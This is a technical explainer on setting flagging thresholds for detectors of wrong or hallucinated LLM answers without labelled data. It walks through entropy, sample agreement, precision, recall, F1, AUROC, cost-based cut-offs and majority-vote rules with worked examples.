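# Choosing a flagging threshold for answer-reliability detectors without labelled data

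## Reliability detectors, thresholds and the missing labels

Large language models produce fluent answers whether or not the answers are right. A reliability detector scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, and software flags the answer if its score reaches a chosen threshold. The software might then show a warning beside the text, refuse to answer, or refer the case to a person. Researchers mostly study these detectors as uncertainty quantification or hallucination detection. A hallucination is a plausible answer that is false or that is not supported by the documents the model received.

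Suppose a travel insurer launched a chat assistant on its website this morning, and nobody has marked any of its answers right or wrong. A customer asks whether her policy covers a cancelled ferry, and the assistant says yes. The detector gives this answer a score of 0.62, where higher scores mean greater risk, and the developer has to decide whether that score should trigger a warning. If a claims specialist had already marked a few hundred answers about the firm's policies, the developer could look up how often answers with similar scores were wrong.

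The software still needs a threshold. OpenAI's *hallucination detection*, a documentation page for a check that compares answers with a store of trusted documents, shows a sample configuration with a confidence threshold of 0.7. AWS's *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the reference page for a comparable filter on Amazon's cloud service, lists the threshold as a required field. The developer can choose whether that filter blocks an answer that fails or only records the result. If the insurer copied 0.7 into its settings, the detector could flag most of the wrong answers or hardly any, depending on which detector it is and what customers ask.

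### Kinds of score

Agreement among sampled answers is the simplest signal. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how many answers match. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, sampled five responses per question, took the majority answer as final and used the number of matching answers as a score.

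Counting matches works badly when answers are whole sentences, because "at noon" and "at 12 pm" are different strings. Entropy over meanings, usually called "semantic entropy", avoids this problem. A second model groups the samples that mean the same thing, and the score measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. With five samples, the entropy ranges from 0 when all share one meaning to ln 5, about 1.61, when all differ. If four share a meaning and the fifth differs, it is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant that uses the answering model's probabilities for each group instead of counts and has no fixed maximum.

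Token probability needs only one answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score for the whole answer. This sum drops as the answer gets longer, even if the probability per token stays the same. Five tokens at probability 0.9 each give −0.53, while fifty give −5.3. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect, so both answers score −0.105.

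Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a detector can check whether the reasoning chains from several samples contradict each other. Xu and colleagues did this with a language-inference model, a classifier that estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another. The resulting score can detect problems that agreement between final answers misses, such as when five chains reach the same answer from incompatible facts.

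Stated confidence takes even less compute, since the developer only asks the model how sure it is. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, caution that the number may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge. They also point out that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide token probabilities and internal activations. Developers can still use stated confidence and scores that compare sampled texts with these models.

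Classifiers on internal activations, or probes, take as input the numbers that a model computes in its intermediate layers, so the developer must have access to the model's internals. Most also need labels for training, before anyone chooses a threshold. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 41 methods that use such activations and found that 34 fit a model to labels, either marks of correctness or the output of another detector.

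| Score | Scale | Answers to flag |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among five samples | 0 to 5 | low scores |
| Entropy over meanings, five samples, by count | 0 to 1.61 | high scores |
| Log-probability of the answer | no minimum, up to 0 | low scores |
| Contradiction between reasoning chains | −1 (contradiction) to 1 (support) | low scores |
| Stated confidence | 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 | low scores |
| Classifier trained to detect wrong answers | 0 to 1 | high scores |

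A developer can read a risk score as a probability only if the score is calibrated, so that about 30% of the answers scored 0.3, for example, are wrong. Many scores on a scale from 0 to 1 are not calibrated. In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, a self-consistency method gave most answers risk scores between 0.05 and 0.20, but between 39% and 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. Calibration also varies by model and task. Using the same method of asking models for their confidence, Wang and Zhang measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 1 percentage point for GPT-5-mini on questions within a conversation, and 64 points for the small model Qwen3-4B on questions that combine several facts.

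### The basic measures, from 100 answers

The following table holds 100 invented answers with marks of right and wrong. High scores mean risk.

| Risk score | Wrong answers | Correct answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The error rate, written π, is the share of all answers that are wrong, here 0.30. A wrong answer counts as a positive, because wrong answers are what the detector is there to catch. (Usage varies. Liang and colleagues call the correct answers positive, so a reader comparing figures across papers should check.)

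If the software flags every answer that scores 0.7 or more, it flags 26 answers, of which 18 are wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 18/26 or 0.69. It depends on the error rate as well as on the detector. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the software flags, 18/30 or 0.60. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, 8/70 or 0.11. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.64 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector with good precision but very low recall cannot have a high F1.

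Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 24 of the 30 wrong answers but also raises 20 false alarms. Recall rises to 0.80, precision falls to 0.55, and F1 barely changes, at 0.65. Raising the threshold to 0.9 gives a precision of 0.83 but a recall of only 0.33, and F1 drops to 0.48. That is a poor result, because flagging all 100 answers without any detector gives an F1 of 0.46, with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 1. On any task, the F1 from flagging everything is 2π/(1+π), where π is the proportion of answers that are wrong.

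AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, involves no threshold. It is the probability that a random wrong answer ranks as riskier than a random correct one. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average and a perfect one 1. The table contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 1,596 of them, and the two scores tie in 280. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,596 + 140)/2,100, or 0.83.

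### Why a good AUROC leaves the threshold open

Most research on detectors reports AUROC or a similar ranking measure. Liang and colleagues surveyed 159 papers. Of the 146 that tested scores against the correctness of answers, 81 reported only ranking measures. Kang and colleagues explain that researchers prefer these measures because they don't require a separate cut-off for every method, which makes comparisons across models and datasets more robust. That is a fair reason to use them for choosing between detectors.

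AUROC does not help in choosing a threshold. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged. The table shows how much a threshold's results can change while AUROC stays the same. Suppose an update to the detector squares every score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.7 becomes 0.49. The order is the same, so AUROC stays at 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags 12 answers instead of 44 and catches 10 of the wrong ones instead of 24.

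A ranking is enough when someone can review answers in batches. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), a benchmark on automatic marking of student work, gives the example of sending the most uncertain fraction of responses to human review. A school that can recheck fifty essays, for instance, can take the fifty most uncertain. The insurer's customer is waiting for a single answer, with no batch to rank it against, so the insurer needs a threshold. Some recent evaluations measure the two uses separately. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC for ranking and another measure for deployment at a fixed threshold.

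### Tuning with labels

When labels exist, setting a threshold is routine. The developer collects answers from the task and has people or a trusted procedure mark them right or wrong. The developer keeps these labelled held-out data separate from the data used to build or test the detector, runs the detector on them, tries each possible cut-off, and keeps the one that best meets a chosen goal, such as the highest F1 or a recall of at least 0.80. The developer then tests this task-specific threshold, unchanged, on a fresh set of answers. Papers often call choosing the threshold this way "threshold calibration", which does not necessarily mean that the detector's scores are calibrated.

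If the 100 answers above were the held-out data, a threshold of 0.5 would be best for either goal, but the margin for F1 is small. If the claims specialist changed her mind about one of the six wrong answers that scored 0.5, a threshold of 0.7 would have the higher F1, at 0.65 compared with 0.63.

Published evaluations follow this procedure with modest amounts of data. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (2026) set one threshold per method on 100 separate samples and fixed it before the main test. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) took its threshold from a validation set's receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off. Wang and Zhang reserved 50 examples for methods that needed tuning.

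The procedure works well when the held-out answers resemble the later ones. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tuned 19 detectors on 500 labelled answers for every target recall from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, then measured their recall on 1,000 further answers. With Llama-3-8B and trivia questions in both sets, 17 of the 19 missed the target by less than 0.05 on average. Stated confidence missed by 0.17, probably because models tend to state a few round numbers, which leaves few possible thresholds.

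### When the labels are missing

*Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, observes that sampling-based methods may require no detector training, but uncertainty scores typically require threshold calibration. A developer who picks a training-free method because there are no labels may therefore still need labels to set the threshold.

Labels can be missing for several reasons. A new product has no past answers to mark as right or wrong. Open-ended questions have no answer key. Kang and colleagues note that comparing strings with a reference answer often fails to recognise a correct paraphrase, and that a language model acting as judge can introduce its own biases. In medicine or law, an expert may have to mark each answer, and marking a few hundred takes a lot of time.

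Labels also become outdated when the developer changes the model, because they apply to the old model's answers. The new model's error rate can be very different. Wang and Zhang found that Qwen3-4B answered about 26% of a set of multi-fact questions correctly and GPT-5-mini about 62%, so switching from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini would cut the error rate from about 74% to 38%. Benchmark researchers can grade the new answers against a key, but the insurer would have to send them to the claims specialist again. Xu and colleagues chose thresholds without tuning because held-out data may not be available in real use.

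Without labels, a developer's options depend on how much of a table like the one above they can still fill in. With no data, they know only the scale in the left-hand column and have to base the threshold on what the score means. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) studies detectors that return a probability of hallucination, and flags a response when that probability exceeds 0.5. This rule needs no examples and can serve as a universal threshold, meaning one cut-off for every task. Its reliability depends on how accurate the probabilities are, so the same study checks whether the share of responses flagged is larger or smaller than the share that are hallucinated.

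A developer with unlabelled answers can also fill in the right-hand column. After a week of traffic, the insurer will be able to see that 12 answers scored 0.9 and 32 scored 0.1, but not how many in each row were wrong. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives a method for this case, which tests whether the entropies of an answer's tokens fit a reference distribution representing sound answers. Without labels, the method builds the reference from all the collected answers, including any wrong ones.

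Labels from another task give the developer a complete table, but for different questions. The insurer might have a thousand marked answers about car insurance, or download a public trivia set, and use those to tune a threshold for the new task. How well this works depends on whether scores relate to errors in the same way on both tasks. Unlabelled answers from the new task can reveal a shift in the scores, but not which answers are wrong.

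*WildTrace* (2026) compared thresholds tuned on matching labels, tuned on labels from a different distribution, and set without a labelled validation set. It studied a related problem, detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, so its figures do not transfer directly to detecting wrong answers. Detection was best with matching labels and worse with labels from a different distribution. Thresholds set without labels reached an average accuracy of 0.664 at best, below what supervised tuning achieved.

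## How the threshold and the error rate set precision, recall and F1

The threshold sets recall (R) and the false-alarm rate (A), regardless of how common wrong answers are. Precision and F1 also depend on this error rate, so the same detector at the same threshold can have high precision and F1 on one task and very low values on another.

If a share π of all answers is wrong, the wrong answers that the software flags make up πR of the total. The correct answers make up 1−π, and the false alarms among them come to (1−π)A. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

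precision = πR / (πR + (1−π)A)

F1 simplifies to twice the number of wrong answers caught, divided by the number of answers flagged plus the number of answers that are wrong. In shares of the total, that is:

F1 = 2πR / (π + πR + (1−π)A)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers at three error rates.

| Error rate | Wrong answers caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
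|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 2% | 16 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The detector is the same in every row, but at an error rate of 2% only about one warning in 13 is right, because 20% of the many correct answers is far more than 80% of the few wrong ones.

The ratio of justified flags to false alarms equals π/(1−π) multiplied by R/A, where π is the error rate, R is recall and A is the false-alarm rate. The threshold controls only R/A, which is 4 here. At an error rate of 2%, π/(1−π) is 1/49, so there are about 12 false alarms for each justified flag. To bring precision back to 0.80 while still catching 80% of wrong answers, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, or four false alarms among the 980 correct answers.

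### Which error rates are realistic

Research on detectors often uses small models, which are frequently wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. The models' error rates ranged from 28.5% for Ministral 8B on trivia to 82.7% for Gemma 3 4B on medical questions.

Leading models were close to the 50% case on hard factual questions in late 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, reported that even the best models gave right answers only slightly more often than wrong ones on its AA-Omniscience test. By spring 2026, the *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 with 57% of questions right and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 20, so it got about 37% wrong and declined or only partly answered the rest. On *AA-Omniscience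 v1.1*, a later version that drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 has 79% right and a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong.

If a developer switched from the first model to the second on such questions, and the detector kept its recall of 0.8 and false-alarm rate of 0.2, precision would fall from 0.70 to 0.35. Users would see fewer wrong answers, but a larger share of the warnings would flag correct answers.

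Error rates at or near 2% are realistic on tasks that a model has largely mastered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, and the top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Error rates can also be this low on tasks that people find hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

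However, error rates can still be high. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, and refused 9% of them, so it got about 38% wrong. A single model's error rate also varies by type of task. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 was wrong on about 44% of questions it answered from memory and 22% of those it answered with web search.

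These comparisons hold recall and the false-alarm rate fixed to isolate the effect of the error rate. In practice, both can change along with it. In tests by Phillips and colleagues, entropy over meanings had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama 3.2 3B's trivia answers but only 0.69 on its medical answers. The medical task had more errors, which helps precision, but the detector was also worse at telling them apart from correct answers.

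### The F1 from flagging everything

If a detector flags every answer, R = A = 1, so precision equals the error rate π and F1 equals 2π/(1 + π). This baseline F1 is 0.67 at an error rate of 50%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.04 at 2%.

An F1 means little without a baseline, which here is the F1 from flagging every answer. The example detector's F1 of 0.44 at a 10% error rate is more than twice the baseline, while its F1 of 0.80 at a 50% error rate is only a fifth higher than the baseline. For Gemma's medical answers, the baseline is 0.91, so a detector with an F1 of 0.90 would score worse than flagging every answer.

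Flagging everything is the right comparison because it gives a higher F1 than flagging at random. If the software flags a random share c of answers, recall and the false-alarm rate both equal c, and F1 is 2πc/(π+c), where π is the share of answers that are wrong. F1 therefore rises as the software flags more. With half the answers wrong, flagging a random half gives an F1 of 0.50 and flagging all of them gives 0.67. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved more generally, in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, that if a score contains no information, flagging everything maximises expected F1, however rare the positives are. Some evaluations report this baseline, including *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tests a commercial model that returns probabilities for ten kinds of AI misbehaviour, among them hallucination.

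F1 also depends on which class counts as positive, since it doesn't count correct decisions about the other class. At an error rate of 2%, the example detector leaves 788 answers unflagged, of which 784 are correct. If correct answers were the positives, its F1 would be 0.89 instead of 0.14.

### A threshold from costs

If the developer knows roughly what mistakes cost and the score is calibrated, they can set the threshold with a simple rule. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule for classifiers in general by comparing the expected cost of each decision.

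Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, f the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. Flagging the answer has an expected cost of (1−p)f, since it is a mistake only if the answer is correct. Leaving the answer unflagged has an expected cost of pm. Flagging is cheaper when pm is greater than (1−p)f, which rearranges to:

flag when p > f / (f + m)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.1, and the software will flag many answers that are probably correct. This is rational, and Elkan gives the example of a bank that declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

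The cost of an error is the extra expense compared with handling the same answer correctly. Suppose the travel insurer sends every flagged answer to its claims specialist, whose check costs $2, and a wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $40 on average. The firm pays for the check whether or not the answer is wrong, so a false alarm costs $2 more than leaving a correct answer unflagged, and a miss costs $38 more than catching a wrong answer. The threshold is 2/(2+38), or 0.05.

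Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good applicant and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. The table mixed two baselines by counting the profit lost on a good applicant as a cost of refusing the loan, when it should have been counted as a gain from approving it.

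The threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. An insurer that cannot put a dollar figure on a wrong answer can still use the rule if it can estimate that a miss is, for example, about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

The error rate does not appear in the cost rule, but it affects p. Elkan showed that if the score distributions for wrong and correct answers each stay the same, the odds that an answer with a given score is wrong change in proportion to the overall odds, π/(1−π). In the invented set of 100 answers with an error rate of 30%, six of the 18 answers that scored 0.5 were wrong, or 33%. If the error rate fell to 10%, about 11% of answers with that score would be wrong, and at 2% only about 2% would be. The insurer, with a cut-off of 0.05, would flag these answers at error rates of 30% and 10% but not at 2%. The cost rule gives one cut-off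 for the probability, but the corresponding raw score can differ from task to task.

### The threshold with the highest F1

Many developers don't know how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, and researchers who study detectors often tune thresholds for F1 instead. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for a calibrated score, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best attainable F1. If that F1 is 0.60, the software should flag answers with at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

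F1 equals twice the number of wrong answers caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number wrong. Flagging one more answer adds 1 to the denominator and, if that answer has a chance p of being wrong, adds 2p to the numerator on average. The extra flag raises F1 if the ratio of these additions, 2p, is greater than the current F1. The developer should therefore keep lowering the threshold until p has dropped to half of F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

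The 100 answers illustrate the rule. From the highest score to the lowest, the groups' shares of wrong answers are 0.83, 0.57, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06. Flagging the top two groups gives an F1 of 0.643, half of which is 0.321. The third group's share, 0.333, is just above this, so flagging it too raises F1 to 0.649. Half of that is 0.324. The fourth group's share, 0.17, is well below this, so flagging it would lower F1. The best threshold on the raw score is therefore 0.5.

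On a calibrated score, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. A tuned threshold below 0.5 therefore doesn't by itself show that the probabilities are too low. Guo and colleagues found that the best threshold for F1 had a median of 0.35 across their benchmarks, but they point out that even a calibrated score would have had its best threshold at about 0.42.

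The rule is hard to use on a new task because the best F1 is unknown. Finding it normally requires labels, although a developer can estimate it from unlabelled answers if the scores are calibrated. The best F1 also changes with the error rate. The next table shows this by varying only the error rate, π, while keeping each threshold's recall and false-alarm rate from the 100 answers.

| Flag scores of at least | F1 at 2% errors | F1 at 10% | F1 at 50% | F1 at 80% |
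|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **0.24** | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | **0.46** | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.37 | **0.77** | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.75 | **0.90** |
| 0.1 (everything) | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The threshold that gives the highest F1 depends on the error rate. A developer who tuned the detector on a task with 50% errors would choose a threshold of 0.5. On a task with 2% errors, that threshold would give an F1 of 0.10, while the best threshold would give 0.24. On a task with 80% errors, the best threshold gives an F1 only 0.01 higher than flagging every answer.

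When the score is weak, the rule can set a threshold so low that far too many items are flagged. Lipton and colleagues built software to tag biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853, and set each term's threshold to maximise its own F1. For some rare terms the score was almost uninformative. The best attainable F1 for "Platypus" was about 0.0005, so its threshold was about 0.0002, and the software attached the tag to more than a third of the test articles. The problem did not show in the average F1 over all terms. A developer who tunes a separate threshold for each of many topics and checks only the average F1 could miss a topic where the software flags nearly everything.

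### When the two rules disagree

The cost rule and the F1 rule can give very different thresholds for the same answers. The following table applies both rules to the 100 answers. The insurer pays $2 for each check and $40 for each miss. The second developer runs a casual quiz game and judges a false alarm to be three times as harmful as a miss, so a false alarm counts as 3 points and a miss as 1.

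| Flag scores of at least | F1 | Insurer's cost | Quiz game's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | $824 | 26 points |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | $532 | 36 points |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | $328 | 66 points |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | $216 | 122 points |
| 0.1 (everything) | 0.46 | $200 | 210 points |

For the insurer, the cheapest policy is to check every answer, because even in the lowest group 6% are wrong, which is above the 5% cut-off. This policy has the lowest F1 in the table, but the threshold with the highest F1 would cost the firm $128 more per 100 answers. The quiz game has a cut-off of 3/(3+1), or 0.75, and should flag only the top group. If its developer chose the threshold with the highest F1, the loss would be 66 points, compared with 30 if the game never showed a warning.

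Maximising F1 implicitly assumes how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. On these answers, the threshold with the highest F1 would minimise total harm if a false alarm were 0.48 times as bad as a miss. Lipton and colleagues showed that this ratio equals the number of wrong answers caught divided by the sum of wrong answers caught, wrong answers missed and false alarms, here 24/(24 + 6 + 20). The ratio shrinks with a worse detector or a lower error rate. If the best F1 were 0.20, maximising it would treat a false alarm as about one-ninth as bad as a miss, even though the real consequences of a mistake had not changed.

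The F1-maximising decision about one answer also depends on the other answers. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a 10% chance of being positive gets a flag if it is the riskiest in its batch. If all the others in a large batch have a 50% chance, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same case gets no flag. For the insurer, whether a customer sees a warning about her cancelled ferry would depend on what other customers asked that week. F1 is therefore a poor target when the costs are known, but it is still a compact way to compare detectors on the same task.

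### What no threshold can repair

A detector ranks answers by risk, and the threshold sets how far down the ranking to flag. Moving the threshold trades missed errors against false alarms but doesn't change the ranking. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that if a score ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities, some threshold on that score achieves the best possible F1, even if the score is badly calibrated.

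Changing the threshold can't help if the detector scores answers in the wrong order. In the invented set, two of the 30 wrong answers scored 0.1, the same as 30 correct ones, so any threshold low enough to flag those two flags all 100 answers.

Better ranking requires a different score. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) compared two scores for telling correct from incorrect answers. The log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.578, not much better than a random order. The other score, based on the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.693. To compute it, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers over 50 labelled questions, then measured how far each new answer's activations lay in that direction. This required labelled questions, which a developer without labels does not have.

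Entropy over meanings needs no labels, but it has a serious limitation. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the answer gets the safest possible score. To study how much this matters, Phillips and colleagues gave 1,000 questions from each of three sets (general trivia, biomedical research and medical exams) to Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B. For each question, they generated one answer at low randomness, which a language model marked right or wrong, and ten at higher randomness to compute the entropy.

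On trivia, a substantial share of Qwen's answers had entropy at or near zero, and these included both correct and wrong answers. Entropy still had an AUROC of 0.844 there, but any threshold must flag either all the answers with exactly zero entropy or none of them. If a quarter of the wrong answers had zero entropy, recall could not exceed 0.75 unless the software flagged every answer.

The researchers also trained a probe on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer would be correct. It gave different risk scores to Qwen answers that all had zero entropy, often scoring the wrong ones higher. The probe alone had an AUROC of 0.888, and combining it with entropy raised this to 0.910.

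Adding the probe to entropy over meanings raised AUROC in five of the 12 combinations of model and question set, including all three for Qwen. It lowered AUROC in the other seven, including all three for Llama and all three for Ministral. The largest drop was from 0.772 to 0.628, for Ministral on medical questions. There is strong evidence that entropy can miss confidently wrong answers, but weaker evidence that adding the probe solves this problem.

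Phillips and colleagues also tested the scores at specific thresholds. They chose each threshold on a labelled set to keep the error rate among unflagged answers within a target, tried targets from 5% to 30%, and measured the average gap between the target and the actual error rate on new answers. For Gemma on trivia, entropy and the probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but the average gap was about 21 percentage points for entropy and 7 for the probe. The entropy figure varied widely when the researchers resampled the roughly 150 test answers. On medical questions, the average gap for entropy was between 20 and 60 points, depending on the model.

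For Ministral on biomedical questions, the scores based on entropy or token probability could not bring the error rate among unflagged answers down to 15% without flagging nearly everything, because too many of the answers with the safest scores were wrong. A developer who relies on entropy alone must flag every answer to catch the errors that the model repeats in every sample. The tests covered only short answers and small models, and larger models may give more or fewer wrong answers that look safe.

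## Setting the threshold from the meaning of the score

A developer who has no answers from the task can still look for a point on the scale that has a meaning of its own. This might be a bare majority on a count of matching answers, or zero on a scale from contradiction to support, where the two balance. Detectors that compare samples usually don't set their thresholds this way. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes several that use an empirical threshold, which researchers choose by looking at data.

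### A majority among five samples

Xu and colleagues call the number of samples that match the final answer the "answer discernibility score" and treat a low score as a sign of risk. With five samples, they set the threshold at 2.5, the midpoint of the scale from 0 to 5. The software therefore flags an answer with one or two matching samples and accepts an answer with three or more. Since the score is a whole number, any threshold between 2 and 3 has the same effect.

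The rule comes from *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used it to decide when a model should look something up. If fewer than three of five samples agreed, the software searched for evidence and rewrote the model's reasoning. The researchers also tried other cut-offs on 250 questions that each required several facts, and final accuracy peaked near three votes. Lower cut-offs left too many wrong answers unchanged, while at higher ones the software mostly rewrote answers that were already right.

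This supports the majority rule, but the evidence comes from a single set of questions, chosen so that an older model got half of them right. On a task where the model is usually right, wrong answers would start to outnumber correct ones at a lower vote count. The test also measured accuracy after rewriting, which depends on the search as well as on the flags.

Using a majority as the threshold means assuming that the share of matching samples is close to the chance that the answer is right. It also means assuming that a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, since the cost rule gives a cut-off of 0.5 only in that case.

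The first assumption fails when a model has learned something false. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tested a consistency check on a dataset of updated facts, where the model's knowledge was often out of date. The check triggered a correction in only 37% of cases, because the model often repeated the outdated fact consistently. If the travel insurer changed its ferry cover in January and the model learned the old terms, all five samples could agree on a rule that no longer applies.

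Five votes are also a noisy measure of how consistent the model is. Suppose it gives one answer 60% of the time and scatters the rest over many others. That answer will get fewer than three of five votes in about 32% of runs, so the software will flag it in some runs and not in others. With 25 samples, it would fall short of a majority in about 15% of runs, but the developer would have to pay for 25 answers to every question.

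### Adding the reasoning behind the answers

Xu and colleagues' second score, the "process discernibility score", also uses the reasoning that leads to each answer. The score has two parts, and low values again mean risk.

One part compares the five responses in pairs. For each sentence in one response, a language-inference model estimates how strongly each sentence in the other response supports and contradicts it. The software subtracts the contradiction estimate from the support estimate and keeps the highest difference for each sentence. The pair's score is the lowest of these values, so a single badly supported sentence can determine it. The chain score, S, is the average over all 20 ordered pairs and ranges from −1 for contradiction to 1 for support.

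The other part is the number of matching answers, rescaled to a similar range:

A = 2 × (count − 2.5) / 5

Five matching answers give 1, four give 0.6, three give 0.2, two give −0.2 and one gives −0.6. The process discernibility score is the average of the two parts:

D = (A + S) / 2

The software flags the answer if D is below 0. Xu and colleagues chose zero because a negative value suggests that the responses contradict each other or that their answers disagree. D is negative whenever S is less than −A, so the cut-off for the chain score depends on the level of agreement.

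| Matching answers | Rescaled agreement, A | Software flags the answer if S is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.0 (never) |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The reasoning can make the combined score negative for an answer with three or four votes, or positive for an answer with only one or two. The combined score of a unanimous answer is always positive, however badly the five chains contradict each other, because S stays above −1.

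In one of the paper's printed examples, an answer was flagged because of the reasoning behind it, even though four of the five responses gave that answer. The question was whether the directors of two films, *Up and Down* (1965) and *Anna* (1951), came from the same country. GPT-4 incorrectly answered "no" four times and answered "yes" once. The five responses agreed on the director of *Anna* but named four different people as the director of *Up and Down*. The process score was −0.13. With A at 0.6, the chain score must have been about −0.86, well below the −0.6 needed to flag the answer. The answer count alone did not flag it, because 4 is above 2.5.

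Zero has a clearer meaning for A and S than for their average, D. A is zero when an answer gets half the votes, and S, the chain score, is zero when support and contradiction are equal. D can be zero because strong agreement cancels strong contradiction. One extra vote offsets a fall of 0.4 in S only because the two parts have a similar range and equal weight. An answer with four votes and an S of −0.5 has a D of 0.05, so it is not flagged even though its reasoning is mostly contradictory.

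Contradictory reasoning doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues looked through correct answers that the process score had flagged and found that in some, the model had reached the same result by different valid routes.

### Questions with few possible answers

The majority rule can't work on yes/no questions. One of the two options always gets at least three of the five votes, so a threshold of 2.5 never flags anything. If the insurer's assistant is asked whether a policy covers a cancelled ferry and answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, the customer sees a "yes" with no warning.

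This problem is milder for multiple-choice questions. The next table shows how often, with five samples, each cut would flag an answer from a model that guesses at random.

| Possible answers | Cut of 2.5 | Cut of 3.5 | Cut of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 63% | 94% |
| 3 | 37% | 86% | 99% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% | 99.6% |

Xu and colleagues therefore raised the threshold for the answer count to 4.5 on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so that only a unanimous answer avoids a flag. The higher threshold catches nearly all guessing but causes many false alarms. If a model gets a yes/no question right in 90% of samples, all five samples agree only 59% of the time. The software flags the other 41% of its answers, and about 98% of those flags are false alarms.

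They cite *Chain-of-Knowledge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) for the adjustment, but its rule was less strict. Li and colleagues normally corrected an answer when fewer than half of the samples agreed. On a fact-checking dataset with three possible verdicts, agreement was always high, so they corrected answers when fewer than four of five samples agreed. This threshold, equivalent to 3.5 votes, lets through an answer with one dissenting vote.

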